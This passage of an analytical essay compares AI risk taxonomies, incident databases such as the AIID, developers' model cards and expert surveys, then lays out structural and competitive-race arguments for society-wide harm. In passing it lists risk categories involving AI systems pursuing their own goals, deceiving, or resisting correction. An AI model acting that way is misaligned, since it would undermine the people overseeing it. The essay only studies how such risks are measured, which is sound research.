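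Ledford found 600 incidents in the OECD monitor, with 6,744 news reports, that came from the United States between January 2023 and August 2024 and that the software had labelled as affecting workers. The monitor marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of its incidents overall. So a database that includes possible harm picks up more of people's worries about work, but it can't show which of those worries are justified.

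Incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation. Ledford suggests that the monitor may overrepresent entertainment because it relies on news, and notes that the press covered the Hollywood strikes heavily regardless of how exposed the industry was to AI. A policymaker who used these figures to decide which workers needed help might overlook call-centre staff. The label "workers" covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and engineers under pressure to build AI systems.

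Ledford concluded that neither tracker was detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on AI and labour. The study gives good grounds for that conclusion, but because it examined only what the trackers contained, it can't show how many harms to workers they missed. Estimating that would require other evidence, such as employment and wage statistics.

### Why incident counts are not rates

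Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count of incidents mixes up how much people use AI, how often its use does harm, and how much of that harm gets recorded. The count is the product of the three. If use grows fourfold, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and the proportion recorded doubles, the count rises to four times its earlier level (4 × ½ × 2), even though each use is safer.

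Aviation safety experts account for growth in air travel by dividing deaths by the distance that passengers fly. By this measure, aviation deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. McGregor proposes the same approach for AI and gives the example of autonomous cars, which are becoming safer per mile but could still crash more often in total because more of them are in use. The approach is hard to apply to deepfakes because there is no public count of how many people make or receive them, and harder still to apply to power concentration because it isn't clear what the unit of use would be.

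The proportion of incidents recorded changes with how much effort people put into reporting them. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters for a collection of more than 3,300 reports. With so few regular contributors, a handful of people gaining or losing interest in voice cloning could noticeably change the figures. The AIID also publishes a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more reports, which is sensible for a database that wants wide coverage but makes it harder to compare years.

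Press interest changes as well. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, others a shrinking share, and others come and go. A shrinking share may mean that a harm has become less common, that journalists have lost interest in it, or that something else has become more newsworthy.

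The count also depends on how editors group cases. Paeth and colleagues point out that a chatbot that rarely makes things up can still mislead thousands of people if millions use it. Editors could record these cases in the AIID as one incident or many. McGregor warns that cases of misuse are "approaching an infinity", in which case no group of editors could list them individually. He and others have tried to estimate the current level of AI incidents from incomplete reports, which he called possible but "super hard". The approach is similar to how epidemiologists estimate the size of an outbreak before all the test results are in.

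## The study that set the two records side by side

Rao and colleagues studied what AI developers write about the risks of their own models. They compared this with the MIT AI Risk Repository and the AIID, and in doing so produced figures for how far researchers' lists differ from the record of incidents.

### Three collections under the same headings

The developers' statements came from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Many models there have a "model card", a page of notes on what the model does and where it fails. In July 2024 Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. In 52,983 of these, the section still had the template's instruction to fill in the risks. The 9,668 cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of a risk. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to extract the mentions and sort them into the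 seven domains of the MIT taxonomy.

For the research record, the study used 967 entries from the repository and kept the domain the MIT team had chosen for each. The study attributes these entries to 43 documents, but the 43-document version of the repository held only 777 risks, so the copy used may have included later additions.

The study used the 869 incidents in the AIID as of January 2025. GPT-4o classified each description three times, and the researchers kept a category if it came up at least twice. This reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the model misapplies a category in the same way every time.

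The table gives each domain's share of the three collections, using the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Domain | Researchers' risks (967) | Recorded incidents (869) | Developers' mentions (37,401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 18.1% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Human-computer interaction (overreliance and loss of agency) | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Privacy and security | 11.6% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
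| Malicious actors and misuse | 16.6% | 22.4% | 4.0% |
| Misinformation | 5.8% | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 17.6% | 27.5% | 44.5% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 23.3% | 23.9% | 37.3% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and malfunctions, which make up 82% of their mentions and 51% of the incidents. They hardly mentioned risks to society. Even in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, the distinct risk they listed most often in their cards was that a model needs a lot of computing power and time.

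The developers' column is the least reliable of the three because people copy model cards. Rao and colleagues counted every copy, though 96% of the risk sections they found were exact duplicates. They defend this by saying that the same risk can also appear in several papers, and the same harm in several news reports. But the AIID's editors had already merged 4,406 reports into 869 incidents, so repeated reports of one harm don't raise the incident count the way copied risk sections raise the developers' count.

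The largest gap between the researchers' risks and the recorded incidents is in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, whose share of the risks is five times its share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues write that governance, societal impacts and threats to human agency "together explain fewer than 15% of incidents". That is true, but the actual figure is 5%, or the 44 incidents in the first two domains in the table. The total reaches 115, or 13%, only with the 71 privacy and security incidents, and few people would call privacy leaks a governance problem or a threat to human agency. (Adding up rounded percentages gives 6% and 14% instead of 5% and 13%.)

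### Differences within the domains

The domain totals can mislead, because opposite differences between subdomains cancel out. The next table shows some of the subdomains.

| Subdomain | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 39 (4.0%) | 11 (1.3%) |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 32 (3.3%) | 10 (1.2%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 22 (2.3%) | 10 (1.2%) |
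| Environmental harm | 33 (3.4%) | 0 |
| Governance failure | 27 (2.8%) | 0 |
| Competitive dynamics | 13 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Loss of human agency | 29 (3.0%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44 (4.6%) | 128 (14.7%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 48 (5.0%) | 8 (0.9%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 73 (7.5%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 70 (7.2%) | 202 (23.2%) |

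GPT-4o classified no incidents as environmental harm, governance failure or competitive dynamics. These three subdomains account for just over half of the socioeconomic gap. Incident databases seldom record governance failure or competitive dynamics because they are conditions, not harms. Leaving out the researchers' 40 entries on those two subdomains shrinks the gap in the domain from 14.5 percentage points to 11, so most of it has some other cause.

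System safety makes up a similar share of the two records, 23% and 24%, but covers quite different things in each. Almost all of the incidents in this domain are ordinary failures, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. In the researchers' lists, half of the domain is about AI systems that pursue their own goals or have dangerous capabilities.

The gap for malicious use is only 6 points, which seems small given how much Rao and colleagues emphasize it. The subdomains support their point better. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents and 5% of researchers' risks. Researchers list cyberattacks and weapons far more often than these appear in the AIID, which offsets much of that difference in the overall category. Misinformation is similarly split, with simple falsehoods more common among the incidents and the loss of a shared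 sense of reality more common in researchers' lists.

The gap in human agency depends partly on the choice of taxonomy. In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), Velázquez and three colleagues sorted AIID incidents under DeepMind's headings instead of MIT's. Rao and colleagues report that "human autonomy and integrity" was one of the two most frequent types of harm in that study. DeepMind's category includes manipulation and violations of personal integrity, so it can cover a fake nude photograph of a real woman. Under the MIT taxonomy, the same photograph would normally count as targeted manipulation by a malicious actor. Any claim that incidents rarely involve a loss of autonomy therefore needs a definition of autonomy.

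The total for society-wide risk also depends on how it is defined. The socioeconomic and environmental domain, together with loss of human agency, makes up 21% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the incidents. Adding disinformation and surveillance at scale, along with the loss of a shared sense of reality, raises these shares to 28% and 11%. The researchers' share is still larger under the broader definition, but the ratio falls from about 5:1 to 2.5:1.

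### Could chance or bad labelling explain the gap?

Chance is easy to rule out. For two independent random samples, the standard error of the difference between the socioeconomic shares would be

√(0.181 × 0.819 / 967 + 0.036 × 0.964 / 869) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 14.5-point gap, from about 12 to 17 points. (Starting from the rounded shares of 18% and 4% gives 11 to 17.)

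This is too optimistic, because entries from the same document aren't independent. An author who cares about governance may write five entries on it. In the worst case, all the entries in a document are alike, and the 967 entries count as no more than 43 observations. The interval then runs from about 3 to 26 points, which still excludes zero. But no such calculation can correct for a biased selection of documents or news stories.

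Labelling errors are a more serious possibility. Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository's entries, and it agreed with the MIT team's classification 83% of the time. If it was equally accurate on incidents, it put about 148 of the 869 in the wrong domain. The socioeconomic share of incidents would match the researchers' 18.1% only if there were 157 such incidents instead of 31. For that, 126 of the 148 errors, or 85%, would have to be socioeconomic incidents that GPT-4o had put in other domains, with no errors in the opposite direction. This is unlikely, though the test used short statements of risk, and GPT-4o may be more or less accurate on descriptions of real events.

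A second classification of the AIID also found few socioeconomic and environmental incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a different language model, found no more than three in any year from 2015 to 2025. That is at most 33 in eleven years, close to the 31 that GPT-4o found. The low count is therefore probably not specific to GPT-4o, although both models could make the same error.

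The findings on malicious use and misinformation are less certain. People classified the researchers' risks and a language model classified the incidents, so any bias in the model's classifications affects only one side of the comparison. In the accuracy test, GPT-4o put 32 entries under malicious use and 26 under misinformation, all of which the MIT team had put in other categories. Rao and colleagues reply that many of these entries fit both the model's category and the MIT team's, which is fair, but the bias could still skew the comparison if the model classifies incidents the same way.

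If GPT-4o had classified both sides, the researchers' share for malicious use could have been as high as 20% (161 entries plus 32), leaving a gap of 2.5 points instead of 6. The gap in misinformation could have fallen from 7 points to a little over 4. These are the smallest gaps the published errors allow, because they don't subtract the entries GPT-4o would have moved out of these domains. Still, the malicious-use gap could be small enough to be due to chance.

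### Larger and later collections

The mix of incidents has changed since January 2025. Time reported that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Incidents in the human-computer interaction domain have also risen, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", in which people appear to lose touch with reality after using a chatbot. These changes have made one subject that researchers supposedly neglected less prominent in the record and one they supposedly noticed early more prominent.

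Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor and sorted 9,001 incidents under the MIT taxonomy. They also used a language model, but checked its labels against a person's on 100 incidents and found close agreement. Malicious use made up 43% of the incidents but is still 16% of the risks in the 2026 edition of the MIT repository, so the gap has grown from small in January 2025 to large. Some of the increase comes from the change of sources, because the OECD monitor supplied about two-thirds of the incidents.

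Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. They used 1,901 incidents in which a company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission had provided or deployed the system. Their figures imply that about 200 to 250 of these incidents, or 11% to 13%, concerned power centralization, jobs and inequality, or the devaluation of human work. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, the same three subjects made up 9.6% of the researchers' risks and 3.6% of the incidents. The gap in these subjects therefore disappears when only listed companies' incidents are counted.

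One reason is that the sample leaves out most fraud, because nobody knows which organisation was behind many scams. Malicious use is only 8% of the 1,901 incidents. But that can't be the whole explanation, because removing malicious use from both sides of the earlier comparison leaves the socioeconomic domain with 22% of the researchers' risks and still only 5% of the incidents. Large companies are also more likely than anonymous scammers to lay off staff, dominate a market or train a model on artists' work, and Allmendinger and colleagues count the appropriation of creative work as devaluation. Their sample is too selective to show that the overall gap isn't real, but it does show that journalists and editors can record these harms in some numbers when there is a well-known company to name.

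### Foresight or a blind spot?

Rao and colleagues treat the AIID as incomplete when researchers list a subject more often than it appears there, as with socioeconomic harm, and they call this emphasis "forward-looking". But when researchers list a subject less often, as with fraud and misinformation, Rao and colleagues see a blind spot, which means treating the AIID as a guide to how frequent and serious the harms are.

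This can reasonably be defended, because the absence of a record is poor evidence that a harm doesn't happen. The 128 incidents of fraud and manipulation are good evidence that these harms occur and a reason to take them seriously, but they don't show that researchers have overlooked them. Nearly as many of the repository's documents cover malicious use as cover socioeconomic and environmental harm. The largest shortfall in the researchers' lists, at 10 points, is in discrimination and toxicity, and it would be odd to say that AI researchers overlook bias.

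A list of risks has one entry for each kind of danger, while a log of events has one for each occurrence. Suppose a fire service lists four dangers: kitchen fires, chimney fires, gas explosions and the collapse of a dam upstream. Last year, 75% of its calls were to kitchen fires and none were to the dam, though each makes up 25% of the list. These percentages don't show that the service neglects kitchens or worries too much about the dam, and finding out whether the dam is safe would require an inspection.

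Rao and colleagues come close to conceding this when they suggest that the gap in malicious use probably exists because a single entry can cover hundreds of separate frauds. In one entry, for example, the researchers warn that generative AI can produce realistic pictures of people who don't exist, and that criminals already use them. If that explains the gap, "blind spot" is the wrong term. It would be fair to complain instead that the entries are too vague to help anyone prevent the frauds, but the percentages don't measure that.

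The data therefore support the claim that the two records divide their coverage differently among domains, with a large difference in the socioeconomic and environmental domain. They can't show that either division is right.

Rao and colleagues rely on Velázquez and colleagues for the view that systemic harms are slow to materialise and unlikely to reach the news. Two researchers worked on both studies, and both teams analysed the AIID, which can't show how many harms went unrecorded.

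Under-recording would have to be considerable to close the gap. The AIID had 838 incidents outside the socioeconomic and environmental domain. For that domain to make up 18% of the total, it would need about 185 incidents, six times the 31 that GPT-4o found. Socioeconomic harms would have to be only a sixth as likely as other harms to enter the database. That could well be true of job losses or higher prices, but neither study estimates it.

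"Slow to materialise" and "unlikely to reach the news" are also separate explanations. If the harms are slow to materialise, the number of recorded cases should rise as they arrive, whereas harms that rarely make the news could become common while the number stays low. The MIT AI Risk Repository count was three or fewer a year through 2025, with no sign of a rise. This fits the second explanation, but it also fits harms that have yet to arrive or never will.

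## What researchers say when asked which risks matter most

Unlike lists of risks, surveys can show directly which dangers researchers consider most important, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In a 2025 study, specialists in AI risk put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy.

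### The greatest worries of AI researchers

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). A team at University College London listed everyone who had posted an AI paper on a popular website for research papers between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them. They analysed 4,260 responses, including 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

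They sorted the answers into about 50 topics, assigning up to three topics to an answer that mentioned several things. The table shows the four most common topics and some others that are relevant to the comparison with incidents.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
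| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the result for existential risk as a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term dangers. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any topic gets a small share when there are 50 of them. Privacy's share was only slightly higher, at 4.0%, and that doesn't show that AI researchers don't care about privacy. The difference of half a percentage point between power concentration and existential risk could easily be due to chance.

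Answers about keeping AI systems under human control also went under a separate topic, "alignment and control". Karanam, who did most of the sorting, mentions this larger group in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* when explaining why the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Counting both topics raises the share of respondents to only 4.0% to 7.4%, depending on how many answers mentioned both.

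The figure for power concentration is also low because O'Donovan and colleagues had separate topics for inequality and the conduct of technology companies (2.1%). Together the three topics could account for up to 9.8% of answers, about the same as misuse.

In a rough comparison, researchers' own worries about socioeconomic and environmental risks are much closer to the taxonomies than to the incident record. The shares of all the topics researchers raised add up to about 137%, because some answers counted under more than one topic. Jobs, inequality, power concentration, regulation, energy use, environmental damage and lost creativity make up about 16% of that total, or 14% without regulation, which includes complaints that there is too much of it. The matching socioeconomic and environmental domain has 19% of the risks in the MIT repository but only 4% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues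 classified.

Bias makes up only 3% of the topics in the survey, while discrimination and toxicity account for 14% of the repository and about 28% of the incidents. Researchers also raised concerns with no obvious place in the MIT taxonomy, such as hype (5.1%) and public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%).

Respondents also had worries beyond the one they named as greatest, as their answers to other questions in the same survey show. Few named inequality as their greatest worry, but a large majority agreed that they worried AI would harm some members of the public more than others. A majority also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Hardly anyone wrote about fraud, although some who wrote about malicious use may have had it in mind. But when respondents chose from a list of possible harms, their top three were cybercrime, disinformation and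 the use of people's data without consent. Members of the British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey.

The survey's low response rate is a serious weakness. The published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the final data are only 4.3% of those the team emailed. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The team offered the survey only in English, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The answers were 20 months old when the paper came out in March 2026.

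The two most common worries are also vague. Karanam found that few people who mentioned misuse said who would misuse AI or how. The paper's example of misuse, a comment about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", sounds more like malicious use. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers have many different worries, but not that they rank malicious use above misuse.

### The dispute over asking for probabilities

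O'Donovan and colleagues asked about worries instead of probabilities because they objected to an earlier survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Half said 5% or more. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for such estimates treats researchers as if they could see the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for them to describe their concerns in other ways.

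Other critics made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that some questions told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, said the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics. Critics also noted that some of its funding came from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has campaigned about extinction risk.

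Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She pointed out that she had written in defence of the opposite view, and that her team had invited more people, from more conferences, than in previous years.

Her first reply is reasonable, since researchers' views on extinction are worth knowing even if they are poor forecasts. But sending more invitations doesn't solve the problem of people declining because they dislike the questions, as Dietterich did. If many sceptics do the same, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole.

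### How the MIT study measured severity

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. The aim is for them to learn from one another's arguments without deferring to whoever is most senior.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round survey that ran between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed every round. Each expert had at least two years of experience or at least three substantial research contributions in AI risk or a related field.

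The experts considered the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy and estimated severity only for those they said they knew about. They rated how much harm each risk would cause over five years on a five-level scale, which included descriptions for ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of these kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
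| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

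For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the levels. Suppose someone gave power centralization 10 points for negligible harm, 20 for minor, 30 for substantial, 25 for severe and 15 for catastrophic. That person's probability of catastrophe is 15%, and the average severity is

0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15 out of 5.

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues did not specify these efforts, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

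### The risks that specialists rated most severe

The next table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
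| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems having abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, by accident or because the systems pursue goals of their own. This category overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people deliberately using AI to do damage.

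The order of the five is uncertain because their average severities are almost equal and their intervals overlap. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right. The probabilities are more informative than the averages, which treat every step on the scale as equal even though the financial thresholds rise at least a hundredfold from one level to the next.

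Two of the five, competitive dynamics and power centralization, belong to the socioeconomic and environmental domain. The experts also gave governance failure about a 14% chance of catastrophic harm. Rao and colleagues found no incidents of competitive dynamics or governance failure, so the experts evidently don't take a lack of recorded incidents as evidence that these risks are small.

Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). Three of these five are society-wide risks, but competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Power centralization may have fallen less because, as one expert argued, the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture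 its benefits, and technical measures alone can't easily reverse this.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Saeri and colleagues stress that their figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They invited 826 people who were in their own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 (20%) took part. Other participants put themselves forward or came through professional networks. About 79% of participants were from Europe or North America.

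Limiting experts to subjects they knew may have raised the estimates further, since people often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. It also meant that different people rated different risks. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 155 for governance failure, so the 12% estimate for environmental harm is one of the least reliable results.

The scale puts very different harms at the same level. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule may be far worse than the others at its level, closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. At the other extreme, losses of $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without anything that most people would call a catastrophe. One panellist, writing about discrimination, doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the annual cost below $20 billion. Another asked whether to count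 all the harm done with AI or only the harm that would not have happened without it. A high probability of "catastrophic" harm may therefore partly reflect an expectation of large but diffuse losses.

Specialists may also be poor forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) did. Earlier forecasting studies put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. The MIT team replies that only specialists know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, and that their panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. The true probability could still be 1% where the panel said 10%.

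MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that readers shouldn't combine the 24 probabilities into one figure, because the risks overlap and may affect one another. In the same announcement, Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, says that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks of 10% as intolerable. That would be true of a measured 10%, but this figure is better read as a sign that people who study these risks are alarmed about many of them.

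The study addresses some objections to the AI Impacts survey. Dietterich had complained that the survey's respondents didn't have to justify their predictions. The MIT panel could give written reasons and read other people's. The experts could also express uncertainty by spreading points over five levels. But the study can't show whether the MIT taxonomy leaves out anything important, because the experts had to use its categories.

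### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. Someone may worry most about fraud because it is happening now, and still think a cyberattack on the power grid would be far more severe. The MIT experts also chose up to three risks, from the list of 24, that concerned them most, a question closer to the one asked in London. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked 20th by severity.

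Even among specialists, no risk was a top concern for more than about a quarter of them. Power centralization was chosen far more often than power concentration was in London (3.9%), but the MIT experts could choose three risks instead of one, and their category also covered the unfair distribution of benefits. Someone choosing three risks at random would include any given one 12.5% of the time.

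The two surveys also recruited different people. O'Donovan and colleagues contacted researchers who had published AI papers of any kind, while Saeri and colleagues sought people who study AI's risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some idea of how much this choice can affect the results. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted, and asked whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, but the difference is large.

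Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety concepts, and suggested that explaining them better would help. That may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, so the survey can't show that knowledge causes concern.

Wording mattered in this survey as well. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were overstated. The two statements are compatible, and at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. Quoting only one of the figures would therefore give an incomplete account of what the experts believe.

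The MIT study began more than a year after the London survey closed. Opinions may have changed between the two, but neither team asked the same question on both dates, so their results don't measure any change.

### What researchers work on

Published papers are another sign of researchers' priorities, though funding, fashion and access to data also affect what they study. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, selected from 2,666 in two academic indexes and 117 found by following citations from influential work. The largest group of papers concerned "noise and outliers", such as mislabelled data or damaged images that cause an AI system to make mistakes, and the smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, including AI systems that might resist correction.

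Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than the study of existential risk. This is partly convincing, but their method favours some subjects. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which favours papers on coping with noisy data because systems that do this are usually called "robust". Their search ended in November 2023 and left out discussion forums where many people concerned about existential risk publish their work.

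The review's eight types of risk, adapted from a DeepMind scheme, are all technical. None is specifically for jobs or concentrated power, so the review can't show whether researchers neglect them. It is also a poor guide to research on AI in everyday use. Many of the papers on systems that learn by trial and error used simulations to test them, and the reviewers excluded papers whose findings applied only to a very particular use of AI. A study of one hospital's diagnostic tool, for example, might not qualify.

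In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for research on deployed systems. They collected generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They give the total as 9,439 papers, but their table lists 8,261 under "all generative AI". The total is right only if that row leaves out the safety papers. Safety research is therefore either 12% or 14% of the collection, and the difference is too small to affect their argument.

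Strauss and colleagues report that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' deal with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These figures are easy to misread because they are shares of all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. Their table also gives the proportion of papers in each area that count as safety research. Combining these figures suggests that about one safety paper in six deals with a high-risk area.

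The team found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so the 4% and 6% don't measure how much research examines deployed systems either. A laboratory test of a chatbot's financial knowledge would count if its abstract mentioned finance, while a study of real patients using a chatbot could be missed if its title and abstract lacked the keywords. None of the eight areas covers job losses in general or concentrated power.

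A better indication comes from the papers on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to sort these papers and estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantially with problems after release. The estimate is rough because the models left many papers unclassified. In the whole collection, the team found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which companies use to block harmful material in their products. They counted about 22 on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, but none of these papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

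Studies of deployed systems therefore seem scarce, at least at these 11 institutions, though nobody has a reliable figure for the whole field. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an interest in existential risk, but they didn't test either explanation. Their point about access is easier to verify. Companies hold the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong, and they seldom share them. Outside researchers often have to rely on old chat logs or incident databases, so their studies have many of the same gaps as the incident record.

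## Why researchers expect harm to whole societies

There are few recorded examples of AI harming a whole society, so researchers who expect such harm argue mainly by describing a series of steps that could cause it. Such arguments can sound more convincing than they are, because every step has to hold. If an argument has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The harm might still come about in some other way, so a flaw in the argument doesn't rule it out.

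### Harm without misuse or malfunction

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, make the case for taking "structural" risks seriously roughly as follows:

1. A new technology changes what people gain or lose by acting in certain ways.
2. Even competent and well-meaning people respond to the change.
3. Many people or governments face the same pressures, so replacing any one of them would leave the danger much as it was.
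4. Their responses can add up to great harm, even if the technology works as intended and nobody misuses it.

Researchers cite the European railway system of 1914 as a historical example. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains ran as planned.

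AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If one country used AI to track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them first, the second country would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons, and the editor of an incident database would struggle to connect it to an AI system.

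The third step is the hardest to establish. Anyone who investigates a disaster can find incentives behind it, so it is easy to call a harm "structural" afterwards. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered in 1914, and a few ministers could perhaps have chosen differently. As a test, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently.

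The paper's own example of an Uber self-driving car gives mixed support for the argument. The car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. A braver engineer might have left the emergency braking on and saved the pedestrian, so the pressure was not the whole cause. But that engineer, or any replacement, would have faced the same pressure over the next decision. The argument shows that such pressure can lead to harm, but not how often it does.

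### Competition between developers

The argument about competition applies the same reasoning to the companies that build AI:

1. The first developer to release a more capable system earns much more than the others.
2. Safeguards cost time, money or performance.
3. A developer that takes precautions alone therefore loses ground to its rivals.
4. Each developer cuts its safeguards, even if all of them would prefer a world in which everyone was careful.
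5. Other people bear most of the resulting harm.

Suppose two companies are racing to release a system that will earn the winner $100 billion. If both run three months of safety tests, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, its chance rises to 80% and its rival's falls to 20%. Skipping the tests therefore raises a company's chance of winning by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does, which is worth $30 billion on average.

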